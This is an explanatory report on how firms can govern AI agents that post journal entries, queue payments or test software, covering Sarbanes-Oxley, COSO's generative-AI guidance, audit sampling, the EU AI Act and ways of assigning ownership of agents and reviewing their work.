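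Expertise matters most for the errors that are hardest to see. A reviewer who doesn't know that a year's subscription should be spread over 12 months won't find the $6,000 error by looking for longer. Firms may also find it harder to train expert reviewers if agents do all the routine work. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who had fluent AI help felt that they understood the work but learned the least.

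A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse approval. If the books must close by Friday and only the finance director can delay the close, a junior accountant who finds a problem on Thursday night may approve the entry anyway. There is little direct evidence on how authority affects review, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

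Small differences in effort can also discourage reviewers from rejecting entries. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation, reviewers will probably approve more, as participants did in Beck's experiment when they had to supply a correct value. The firm could ask for a short reason in both cases, or let reviewers send a doubtful entry to a colleague with one click.

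A firm can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If it plants 50 errors among the flagged entries over a few months and reviewers catch 20, their catch rate is about 40%, with a plausible range of 26% to 55%. At that rate, they would probably find about 24 of the 60 real errors in a month's flagged entries. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who catches every swapped digit may still miss most entries posted to the wrong account. The firm also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before the books close.

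## What do control standards, auditors and the law already require?

US law requires most listed companies to have controls that catch material errors in their accounts, and it makes no exception for errors by AI agents. Private companies and teams that test software unrelated to the accounts have fewer such duties. The EU regulates AI directly, but its rules put few demands on agents that keep books, prepare payments or test software.

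### What Sarbanes-Oxley asks of listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Four of its provisions matter most here:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify each quarterly and annual report, and that they have evaluated the company's controls |
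| Section 404(a) | Management | Assess ICFR every year and publish the result |
| Section 404(b) | Outside auditor | Give a separate opinion on ICFR |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify each report again, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one |

Many smaller companies are exempt from Section 404(b). A newly listed company has at least until its second annual report to comply, according to Reporting Norms' newsletter *Welcome to Zero Material Weakness*. The consultancy Embark says the officers' certifications also cover what a company tells investors about its own AI.

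An agent that drafts journal entries falls under these rules because they cover the whole process of producing the accounts, whoever or whatever does the work. The official definition of ICFR includes recording transactions so that the company can prepare proper accounts, and making payments only with management's authorization. Under the PCAOB's standard for ICFR audits, auditors also look at how a company initiates, authorizes, records and processes period-end journal entries. If an agent drafts an entry for $300,000 of unpaid legal fees and the controller approves it, the agent has initiated the entry and the controller has authorized it, and the auditor may test either step.

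Auditors start with the accounts that could contain a material error and work down to the controls over them, so they won't test every agent. At a company with $2 billion in revenue, they would probably ignore an agent that handles $40,000 of petty cash.

Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't prescribe particular controls, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires management to judge its controls against a recognized framework. Most companies use COSO's.

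### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released its guidance on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. It applies the five components of COSO's 2013 framework to AI. If the furniture maker followed COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) for its reconciliation agent, the components would work out roughly like this:

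- Control environment: The firm names an owner for the agent, trains the accountants who use it and keeps the board informed.
- Risk assessment: The firm first asks whether a rule-based bot would do the job more reliably. If it chooses an agent, it lists what could go wrong, and updates the list before any significant change to the model, prompts or data takes effect.
- Control activities: People review the agent's work in proportion to the risk, and nobody who can change its settings can also approve its output.
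- Information and communication: The firm keeps the agent's prompts, inputs, outputs and sources, along with the version of the model, and tells other teams about changes that affect them.
- Monitoring activities: The firm tracks errors continuously and retests the agent in more depth from time to time, because a gradual loss of accuracy is easy to miss.

COSO also sorts AI into eight types by what it does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. The finance examples below are illustrations, and the controls are only some of those COSO lists.

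| Type of capability | Example | One control COSO suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading a supplier's invoice | A person checks any field the AI is unsure about |
| Data transformation and integration | Putting three banks' files into one format | Reconcile the data before and after conversion |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching receipts to invoices | Periodically redo reconciliations by hand |
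| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running a month-end close across several programs | Simulate changes in how work is routed before using them |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting next quarter's cash | Compare forecasts with actual results |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Looking for duplicate suppliers | Regularly adjust the level that triggers an alert |
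| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarizing a new accounting rule | Require citations |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a programmer write code | Verify output before it enters official records |

One agent can belong to several types. A payment agent that reads an invoice, matches it to an order and queues the payment belongs to at least three, so a firm would have to combine the controls for each type.

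COSO describes an accounting error by an AI process that estimated a company's unpaid bills from past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The accountants found the gap when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, but the close took longer and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the estimating logic at every close. COSO doesn't name the company, so the case may be invented, but it's a plausible example of an ordinary accounting control catching an AI error.

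### When a company relies on an agent

For listed companies, the most important part of COSO's guidance is probably its test for when management relies on AI. Under its working definition, management relies on AI when it depends on AI output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

In COSO's example of reliance on AI, the AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In its example without reliance, the AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of the matching and documents the review.

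A company that relies on AI needs to keep the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. COSO lists three requirements: 

1. a record of the prompt, settings and model version
2. a clear reason for the choice of sample, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions
3. enough evidence to support both the design and the operation of the control

Even when a manager clicks "approve" on an agent's summary, the company must still show that the agent works. This is sensible because reviewers often miss errors.

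The other half of the test looks too generous. If an agent matches 10,000 items and an accountant redoes 200 of them, then under COSO's example the company isn't relying on AI and may be able to keep less evidence. But the accounts also depend on the other 9,800 matches, which nobody has checked, so an auditor could still reasonably ask for the full evidence.

### The agent that posts its own entries

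In the COSO example closest to the work this report covers, a reconciliation agent may post entries without human approval only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks none of the company's policies. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and afterwards the company samples the agent's entries to confirm they are still accurate.

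COSO doesn't explain how to validate a threshold. One way is to run the agent on old items whose correct matches the company already knows. Suppose the furniture maker does this with 2,000 items and uses the results to predict what would happen with 10,000 a month:

| Lowest confidence for automatic posting | Posted automatically | Wrong entries posted | Left for people | Review time at two minutes each |
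|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 190 | 500 | 17 hours |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 67 hours |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 167 hours |

The last row is uncertain because it depends on a single error among the 1,000 test items above that threshold. The real number of wrong entries could plausibly be as high as 28 a month.

The table also shows why COSO warns about "threshold creep". If someone lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 to clear the queue before a deadline, the firm saves 50 hours of review and posts 150 more wrong entries a month. Requiring a second person to approve the change makes it harder to do this without anyone noticing.

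The confidence threshold helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, so a company should check both how many errors score above the threshold and which errors they are.

### What COSO leaves out

COSO's guidance is not law. COSO states that it isn't giving professional advice and that its examples are illustrative. The guidance doesn't repeat existing advice on ordinary IT general controls or segregation of duties in accounting software, although COSO says companies still need both.

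It also gives no acceptable error rate, confidence level or sample size. COSO suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change from pass or fail to a set of tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leaks and other qualities. This is reasonable for a system whose output varies, but each company must then choose its own tolerances and defend them to an auditor.

Three professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote COSO's guidance. Professional associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors fund COSO, and their members get paid to design and test controls. That financial interest doesn't make the guidance wrong, but COSO presents no evidence that companies following it make fewer errors.

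### Why the usual audit tests don't fit agents well

Auditors can't test an agent once and rely on the result for years, as they can with a fixed automated control. They could instead test a sample of its work, as they would with a clerk. For a control that people perform many times a day, a common sample is 25 items, but an agent with a 2% error rate would pass such a test about 60% of the time.

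The table below shows what an auditor can conclude from a random sample with no errors:

| Items tested, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible, at 90% confidence | Wrong entries that would mean in 10,000 | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 880 | 60% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 380 | 30% |
| 230 | 1.0% | 100 | 1% |
| 2,302 | 0.1% | 10 | Practically zero |

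The same arithmetic applies to people. A sample of 25 does not prove that a clerk rarely makes mistakes, and auditors accept it partly because they also test other controls. The sample provides less assurance when one agent does the work of several clerks and the company has removed some of the other checks.

When a test allows no errors, chance also decides whether a mediocre agent passes. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses* explains that if an auditor expects no errors in a sample, finding even one is significant, because the test has not given the auditor the desired level of confidence. The agent with a 2% error rate would therefore pass in six companies out of ten and fail in the other four, even though its error rate is the same in all of them.

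The auditor could instead plan for some errors. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, the auditor could test 132 items and accept up to three errors. An agent with a 5% error rate would pass this test about 10% of the time, compared with 28% for the 25-item test. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass 73% of the time. The larger test distinguishes the two agents much better, but someone first has to decide that 5% is acceptable.

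Agents can also change during the year. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.5% until October, when its vendor updates the model, and 5% afterwards. A sample of 25 items spread evenly over the year would include about six from after the update and would have about a two-thirds chance of containing no errors. COSO wants companies to reassess an agent before such an update takes effect. They can do this only if the vendor tells them about the update or lets them keep the old version.

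Agents are easier than clerks to test on old work. A person would need about 77 hours to redo 2,302 entries at two minutes each, but an agent could do it overnight. The hard part is finding 2,302 entries with reliable answers that the agent hasn't already seen. COSO recommends this kind of performance testing, along with human review, continuous monitoring, outside validation and comparing the outputs of independent AI models. Comparing models is probably a weaker check than COSO suggests, because models from different companies share many errors.

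### What the audit and securities regulators have said

No US audit standard seems to specifically address companies' AI agents, so the general standards apply. CalCPA, California's association of certified public accountants, writes that existing standards still largely govern the AI tools auditors use.

The PCAOB faces growing pressure to issue new guidance on AI. PCAOB member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on using AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what it should work on. Dozens of the letters it received named AI and private equity's growing stake in accounting firms as top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight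 for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

In July the PCAOB named a 12-member council to advise on its inspections of audit firms, and automation and AI is one of the council's three subjects (Center for Audit Quality, 2026). By October 1 the PCAOB had updated its plans for standards, research and rules, after its first public comment period on them, according to Hagy (2026) in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job.

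Much of this concerns auditors' own use of AI. It still matters for internal agents, because an auditor might check entries with the same model that drafted them. The agent and the auditor could then make the same mistake, even though the auditor is independent of the company.

The SEC has concentrated on what companies tell investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the SEC has repeatedly warned companies to describe their AI risks more accurately. A company could follow that advice by warning investors that AI may make mistakes, without changing how it checks its agents.

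In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees auditors and publishes the corporate governance code. Under the code, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards should declare whether their material controls worked and describe any that didn't. The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it could apply to a software-testing agent that US rules would not cover. But companies may depart from the code if they explain why, and no auditor has to confirm the declaration. The FRC's 2025 guidance on AI, like much of the PCAOB's work, concerns the tools that auditors themselves use.

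### Has any company blamed a material weakness on an AI agent?

No public filing seems to have done so by early December 2026. Recent disclosures give other causes:

- Nvidia acknowledged material weaknesses on December 4, 2026 and warned that it would have to delay a financial filing. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, covers the disclosure for Axios, which filed the story under investigations and conflicts of interest.
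- The financial data company FactSet reported a weakness in certain IT processes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Financial Software Firm FactSet to Tackle Accounting Weakness* (2026).
- The technology company Kyndryl disclosed weaknesses after reviewing how it managed its cash, but did not restate any accounts, as CFO Dive reports.

The closest thing to an AI-related cause is indirect. KPMG (2026) found that small accounting teams at manufacturers were struggling with unusual transactions while also upgrading their accounting systems to support AI. In those cases, preparing for AI may have contributed to a weakness before any agent had posted an entry.

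A company can report a failed control without mentioning that an agent was involved, so the lack of filings doesn't show that agents are reliable. The main themes in KPMG's figures for 2024 were poor documentation, too little accounting expertise, problems with IT and access, poor segregation of duties and inadequate controls over disclosure. An agent with too many permissions would fit under "IT and access".

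*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures or errors that require compensating many customers. This would help investors learn about some failures, but a misposted journal entry might still go unreported unless the definition also covered errors inside the company.

Most errors by an accounting agent would be too small to create a material weakness on their own. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year before tax, and its auditor treats errors above 5% of that, or $1 million, as material. An agent that makes 200 wrong entries a month, each off by an average of $150, would misstate the year's profit by only $360,000 even if every error pushed it in the same direction.

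A misunderstanding that the agent repeats is more dangerous. If it records $2.4 million of three-year software contracts as an immediate expense, the error could easily exceed $1 million. Even if someone happened to notice the error, the company might have a material weakness unless it could show that another control, such as a monthly comparison with the budget, would reliably catch an error of that size.

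### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its purpose. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Bookkeeping, supplier payments and ordinary software testing are not on the list.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delayed the high-risk rules. For uses on the list, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The EU's reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

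Other duties already apply. The table shows how the Act would probably treat some of the agents discussed so far:

| Agent | Support for staff's AI literacy | Must people know they are dealing with AI? | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the ledger to the bank statement | Yes | No | No |
| E-mails suppliers about their invoices | Yes | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| Tests the program that calculates payments | Yes | No | No |
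| Assesses whether individuals can repay a loan | Yes | Only if it deals with them directly | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Answers customers' questions on a website | Yes | Yes, unless it is obvious | Only if it also has a listed use |

The literacy duty is the only one of these that covers every agent. A company that uses AI must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, taking into account their experience and what the AI does. The law originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but it no longer requires them to guarantee any particular level, so a company could probably comply with a short course on the agent's typical errors.

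The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It protects anyone who deals directly with the system, not only customers, so it covers an internal agent that writes to a supplier's accounts clerk. The duty falls on the provider, which would be the furniture maker if it had built the agent for its own use.

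An internal agent can also be high-risk, as the credit-data agent in McKinsey's example would probably be if the loans were to individuals. In a finance department, the high-risk rules probably don't cover an agent that looks for missing receipts in expense claims, but they probably do cover one that scores employees' honesty to help decide whom to dismiss. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on how to classify such systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

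For software testing, the main question is whether the agent is a "safety component" of a product. The amended Act applies this term to parts that prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the EU, a system has no safety function if its only purpose is automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. An agent that tests a discount calculation is clearly outside the definition. An agent that tests medical device software is a less clear case, although a tool that the manufacturer uses before release usually isn't part of the product.

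Enforcement may be slow at first. National authorities got their powers on August 2, 2026, but each authority can use them only once its government has set it up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The Act therefore adds little to the supervision of most internal finance and testing agents. This may be reasonable, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and other laws deal with misstated accounts. But a company that designs its AI oversight to satisfy the Act would focus mostly on agents that deal with people or make decisions about them, and could easily overlook the agent that posts its journal entries.

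### Extra rules for banks

Banks already use generative AI to automate reconciliations and process transactions, according to Doeren Mayhew's *COSO Releases Roadmap for Governing Generative AI*. In the US, larger banks must have an auditor report on their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) even if their shares aren't listed. A privately owned bank, unlike a privately owned retailer, may therefore have to prove that its controls over an accounting agent work.

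The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on checking models may not cover a bank's accounting agents. The Fed wrote it for quantitative models, such as those that predict loan defaults, and it isn't clear that an agent matching receipts to invoices counts as one. A cautious bank could follow the guidance anyway.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report major technology incidents to their supervisors. The register should show which vendors supply a bank's agents, but not necessarily what each agent does. If an analyst builds a reconciliation agent with a general AI subscription, the register may list only the subscription.

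A European bank that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness will also have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. The bank must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee the system, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

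## Who inside the firm should own an agent?

US law makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify its controls, but it doesn't say who should look after any particular agent. The usual advice is that every agent needs an owner, meaning a named person who answers for its purpose, permissions and results. "Ownership" mixes at least six jobs. For the furniture maker's reconciliation agent, they would be:

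- Setting the purpose: someone decides that the agent will match customers' payments to invoices but won't write off unpaid ones.
- Granting access: someone gives the agent an account that can read the bank file and post to a few ledger accounts.
- Maintaining the agent: someone updates its instructions when the bank changes its file format.
- Approving results: someone reviews the agent's matches before the books close.
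- Checking independently: someone who did none of the above tests whether the reviews catch errors.
- Stopping the agent: someone can switch it off at 9 p.m. on the last day of the month.

Few people know enough to do all six. A controller can tell whether a $25 bank fee is in the right account but may not know how to cancel the agent's credentials. That takes a security engineer a minute, but the engineer wouldn't notice a fee in the wrong account. Letting one person do everything would also be unwise, because they would be checking their own decisions.

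### Four ways to assign ownership

A firm can let each business function own its agents, so that finance owns the reconciliation agent and engineering owns the test agent. The people who answer for the agent then understand its work. BCG, a consulting firm, recommends something close to this for finance, where "agents execute and humans own judgment and exceptions". The typical problem with this arrangement is weak technical control. For example, a finance manager in a hurry might let the agent use an employee's login, give it more access than it needs and forget to remove the agent when the project ends.

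IT or security would handle logins and access much better, and could keep one list of all the firm's agents. But IT may judge an agent by whether it is running, and so miss one that runs without faults but posts annual subscriptions to a single month instead of spreading them over the year. The accountants may miss the error too, because they assume IT is checking the agent's work. Hardly anyone seems to recommend that IT or security own finance agents. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that firms get so little return from agents partly because they leave them to the chief information officer alone. Ownership by IT makes more sense for a test agent, because the technical staff understand that work.

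A central AI office can concentrate scarce expertise and apply the same standards everywhere. The bank Axos has such a team. This works well while a firm has few agents, but the office can become a bottleneck as the number grows. For example, four reviewers who each spend two days on a review can complete about 40 reviews a month. If the firm has 300 agents and each needs a review every quarter, 100 reviews come due each month and the backlog grows by 60. Some teams will then stop asking for approval, as some did at the organizations in the AWS interviews.

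The last arrangement splits the jobs between departments, while a central team sets common rules. That team might require every agent to have its own account and an owner, but review only the 90 agents that can change records or move money. Four people could manage the 30 reviews a month this would take. In Davison's *Get governance right before scaling AI* (2026), Alex Levine of the research firm Gartner advises finance chiefs to assign clear ownership across finance, IT and audit or risk teams. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) calls for each agent to have both a business owner and a technical owner.

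Splitting the jobs can leave some problems that nobody handles. If the bank changes its file format and the agent starts to misread fees, finance may wait for IT to fix the agent while IT waits for finance to report a problem. Joint ownership by finance and IT is therefore a poor rule. It would be better to name the controller as the owner and the finance systems manager as the person who must fix file problems.

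A split arrangement is probably best for most firms with more than a handful of agents, as long as each agent has one person who is accountable for it as a whole. This conclusion is based on reasoning and professional advice, because no published study seems to have compared the results of the four arrangements.

### What is known about firms' choices

There is little evidence even on how many firms use each arrangement. FutureCFO reports that a study by ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, found that 56% of finance teams advised on their organization's AI and data strategies and 20% owned them. These figures don't measure how many finance teams own agents, because a team may own the strategy without owning any agents, or the reverse. Deloitte's *Finance Trends 2027* also finds that finance leaders are getting more involved in technology decisions and expanding their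 teams to help.

Many firms seem to have started using AI before deciding who does what. In the survey that O'Bannon covers, most finance teams already used AI in accounts payable, but only 39% had built the operating model to use it at scale. An operating model covers staffing and processes as well as ownership, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many of these systems lack an owner.

Naming an owner also helps less if the firm can't tell what the agent did. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 68% of surveyed organizations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. At such a firm, the controller may be formally responsible for the reconciliation agent but unable to tell which entries it posted.

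A firm can test its ownership arrangement by picking ten agents from its system accounts and asking three people separately who may change each agent's limits and who may switch it off. If their answers differ, the firm has found a problem it might otherwise discover only during an incident.

### What ACCA recommends

ACCA published the most detailed recent advice for finance departments, *The agentic shift*, in December 2026. It draws on interviews and roundtables with finance leaders, auditors, fraud examiners, technologists, software vendors and educators in the UK, the US, Europe and China (Umesh, 2026, *Reliability and control risks hold back AI agents in finance, ACCA finds*). ACCA found that failures typically occur when an agent has no identity of its own or has unclear authority. The agent can then follow its instructions exactly and still cause a serious control breach.

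ACCA wants every agent to have a named human owner, clear limits and its own identity. It thinks firms can supervise agents with familiar controls, such as authorization and segregation of duties, and don't need a new system. Firms should settle these points and the controls for detecting errors before deployment, according to Business Quarter's *Governance gaps constrain finance AI adoption* (2026).

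The Hong Kong Economic Journal lists the report's six recommendations in 信報財經新聞's *ACCA:會計專業判斷是確保AI安全應用關鍵*. In English, they are roughly:

1. Set controls for agents.
2. Increase agents' autonomy in stages.
3. Put data, business context, processes and governance in order first.
4. Build technical test environments with clear boundaries.
5. Include the cost of review when assessing the benefits.
6. Keep people in charge, and train a new generation of reviewers.

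Suppose an agent saves a furniture maker's accountants 120 hours of matching a month, but they spend 45 hours reviewing its work and 15 correcting it. The net saving is 60 hours. If the agent's owner gets credit for all 120 while another team does the reviewing, the owner has a reason to give the agent more work even when the firm gains nothing. Charging the review hours to the owner's budget would remove that incentive, but it would also give the owner a reason to ask for less review, so someone else should set the minimum.

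For the second recommendation, Koch and Wellbrock offer a six-level scale. At level 1, an AI system answers questions or writes drafts. At level 2 it prepares decisions, and at level 3 it uses other software with human approval. At level 4 it handles standard cases alone and passes the rest to a person, and at level 5 it works with almost no human intervention. Koch and Wellbrock recommend levels 2 to 4 for small and medium-sized companies. The owner could propose each move up the scale, and someone outside the owner's team could decide whether the error records justify it.

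Alistair Brisbourne, who wrote the ACCA report, said that an agent "can act, but it cannot answer for what it does". This is a good reason to name a person as its owner, but interviews can't show whether firms with named owners make fewer errors. ACCA also represents accountants, who would do much of the reviewing it recommends. Its advice is still sensible, mostly because the advice extends rules that firms already apply to their staff.

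### Where agents fit in the three lines model

Many firms already divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) updated on July 8, 2026. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* explains that the first line is managers and operating staff, who manage risks through their daily work. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who typically advise the first line, set policies and challenge its decisions. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent view of how well the other two are working.

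The model has some official support. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand refers to it in draft guidance for banks and other deposit takers, according to Protecht, which sells risk management software.

An agent belongs in the same line as the people whose work it does. The reconciliation agent is in the first line, under the controller. An agent that searches payments for signs of fraud on behalf of the compliance department is in the second line. If internal audit uses an agent to test controls, that agent is in the third line, and someone outside internal audit should check it.

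IT and security staff are harder to place because they may work in two lines. A security team does first-line work when it creates an agent's account and second-line work when it decides what access the firm's policy should allow. Ideally, different people should do these two jobs. EY gives the second line the job of testing AI models and assessing their performance. Under that arrangement, the risk department would test the reconciliation agent on old items before launch, and the controller would still answer for its entries.

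The boundary between the second and third lines seems to be weakening. Baker Tilly's *Collaboration without compromise* describes a survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals that found the two becoming more integrated, which makes it harder for internal audit to protect its independence. Agents could weaken the boundary further, because internal auditors know a lot about controls and a firm may ask them to write its rules for agents. They would then have to audit their own rules. The updated model calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line work, according to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position*. One safeguard would be to have an outside firm audit the rules.

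### The case against a single overseer

Whoever sets an agent's limits gains power over every decision the agent makes. Shariff argues that agents shift power within an organization to the people who control the agents' goals and permissions, rather than removing it. The firm should therefore audit those people as well as the agents.

The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose the controller gets a bonus for closing the books within five days and also sets the reconciliation agent's confidence threshold for automatic posting. Lowering the threshold would speed up the close and let more errors through without review, so the controller's reports would look better. Protecht similarly argues that managers in general care mostly about meeting their objectives and performance targets.

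An overseer who relies on written policy can also misunderstand how the firm works. Shariff would record each grant of authority in six parts. For a payment agent, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The payment agent, through its own account |
| Action | Queue a payment |
| Object | An invoice that matches its order and delivery |
| Context | Below $5,000, to a supplier whose bank account hasn't changed |
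| Justification | The payments policy that the chief financial officer signed in March |
| Gap between paper and practice | A score for how far the firm departs from that policy |

The last part is Shariff's main addition. Suppose the policy says that the treasurer approves payments above $5,000, but an assistant approves them with the treasurer's login whenever the treasurer travels. A designer who read only the policy would send these payments to the treasurer, and some would wait for a week. If the designer only watched people work, the assistant might be given an authority nobody had granted. Shariff would accept a score only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it, since each group can spot problems the others can't. Shariff has not yet tested the method at a real firm.

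The main objection to extra overseers is that they can make it less clear who is responsible. One careful reviewer might miss 10 of 100 errors. If three reviewers each relax, relying on the other two, and each misses half the errors, then 12 or 13 get past all three even if their misses are independent. The firm then pays for three reviews and catches fewer errors than one careful reviewer would. Three sign-offs also take longer, which encourages people to avoid asking for approval.

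Protecht complains that the IIA's 2026 statement on its model calls internal audit the integrator of assurance, meaning the function that combines the different checks into one picture, but later says only that internal audit "may facilitate" this. A board relying on the statement might not know whom to ask for the full picture.

The objection is strongest when several people answer the same question, so giving each checker a different one makes it much weaker. An accountant can check whether this month's matches are right, a risk manager whether the confidence level is safe, and an internal auditor whether the first two did their jobs. If a bad match gets through, the firm knows which question someone answered wrongly. Two overseers with separate questions are probably enough for most agents, and a read-only agent may need only its owner.

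### Responsibilities for three agents

The table shows how a medium-sized listed company might divide the work. Each cell names one role so that people can't assume someone else is responsible. The only exception is stopping an agent, because it helps if many people can do that.

| Job | Reconciliation agent | Payment agent | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the agent and sets its purpose | Controller | Accounts payable manager | Head of engineering |
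| Agrees to any change in its limits | Chief financial officer | Chief financial officer | Security chief |
| Grants its access | Identity administrator | Identity administrator | Identity administrator |
| Maintains it | Finance systems manager | Finance systems manager | Lead test engineer |
| Tests it before launch and after changes | Risk manager | Risk manager | Engineer from another team |
| Approves its results | Senior accountant | Treasurer | Programmer who didn't request the change |
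| Checks independently | Internal auditor | Internal auditor | Internal auditor, if the software feeds the ledger |
| Can stop it | Anyone working on the close | Anyone in accounts payable or treasury | Any engineer on the project |
| Can restart it | Controller | Accounts payable manager | Head of engineering |

The treasurer releases the payments, so the treasurer doesn't own the payment agent. Otherwise, one person would both instruct the agent and give the final approval. For the same reason, the finance systems manager can change the agents' settings but can't approve their work.

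The conflict of interest is less obvious with the test agent. The head of engineering wants reliable software but also has to release it on time, which is easier when the agent finds fewer faults. An engineer from another team should therefore test the agent by planting faults in the software. When the software calculates supplier payments, the controller's staff should also supply some of the expected answers.

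Suppose the senior accountant notices that the reconciliation agent has posted 40 card fees to the wrong account. The accountant stops the agent and tells the controller. The finance systems manager finds that the bank has renamed a column in its file and corrects the agent's instructions. The risk manager tests the agent on last month's items, and the controller then restarts it and decides how to correct the 40 entries. Months later, the internal auditor can check whether all this happened and whether anyone looked for similar errors in earlier months.

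Levine advises practicing on a low-risk process whose errors are visible and easy to reverse. The firm would treat the first agent mainly as a test of its controls. After each run, staff should be able to reconstruct what the agent planned, accessed and produced, and they should keep a log of failures and fixes. Levine says early pilots are most likely to fail because of unclear controls rather than poor technology. He gives no figures for this in the interview, but the method would reveal gaps in a responsibility table with little risk.

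### When the owner leaves

An agent can easily remain in use after its owner leaves the firm. Suppose an analyst at the furniture maker builds an agent that sorts supplier e-mails, runs it through a personal login and then resigns. If IT closes the login, the agent stops and the e-mails go unsorted. If IT leaves the login open, the former employee still has an active account, and the log lists the agent's changes to records under that person's name.

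Giving the agent its own account avoids both problems, but when its owner leaves the company, the agent keeps working and nobody notices that its warnings go unread. The same thing happens after promotions and reorganizations, and it is harder to catch because the owner is still with the company.

The firm can assign each agent to a job title as well as a named person, and appoint a deputy. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the personnel department can search the agent inventory for that person's name. An agent with no owner after ten working days could automatically lose permission to post entries and go back to drafting them. This would be inconvenient at month-end, so managers would have a reason to find a new owner quickly.

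A new owner should approve the agent again instead of just inheriting it. Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter that would make this easier. It records the agent's purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The new owner should also read the failure log and the latest test results, and ask why the agent has each of its permissions. If nobody can explain a permission, the firm should remove it and check whether the agent still works.

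### When the vendor changes the model

The minimum that Koch and Wellbrock say a firm should manage includes changes to models, prompts, tools and information sources. Notice of a new model often goes to whoever signed the contract, which may be the purchasing department. The contract should name the person who maintains the agent as the contact and let the firm keep the old model long enough to test the new one.

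Suppose the risk manager runs both models on the same 500 old items. The old model gets 490 right and the new one 480. From the totals alone, this difference could plausibly be chance. But suppose the new model gets 12 items wrong that the old one got right, and only two right that the old one got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The manager should also read the 12 new errors, since they may all involve foreign currency and have a single cause.

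The owner then decides whether to accept the new model, but needs the chief financial officer's agreement if the agent's limits have to change. If the vendor switches models without warning, the agent should only write drafts until it passes the test.

The firm can't control everything that affects its agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations' agents interact. If the furniture maker's payment agent queries an invoice and Hartwell Timber's agent replies, the accounts payable manager can change or stop only the furniture maker's agent. The manager should therefore treat the reply like any other outside message.

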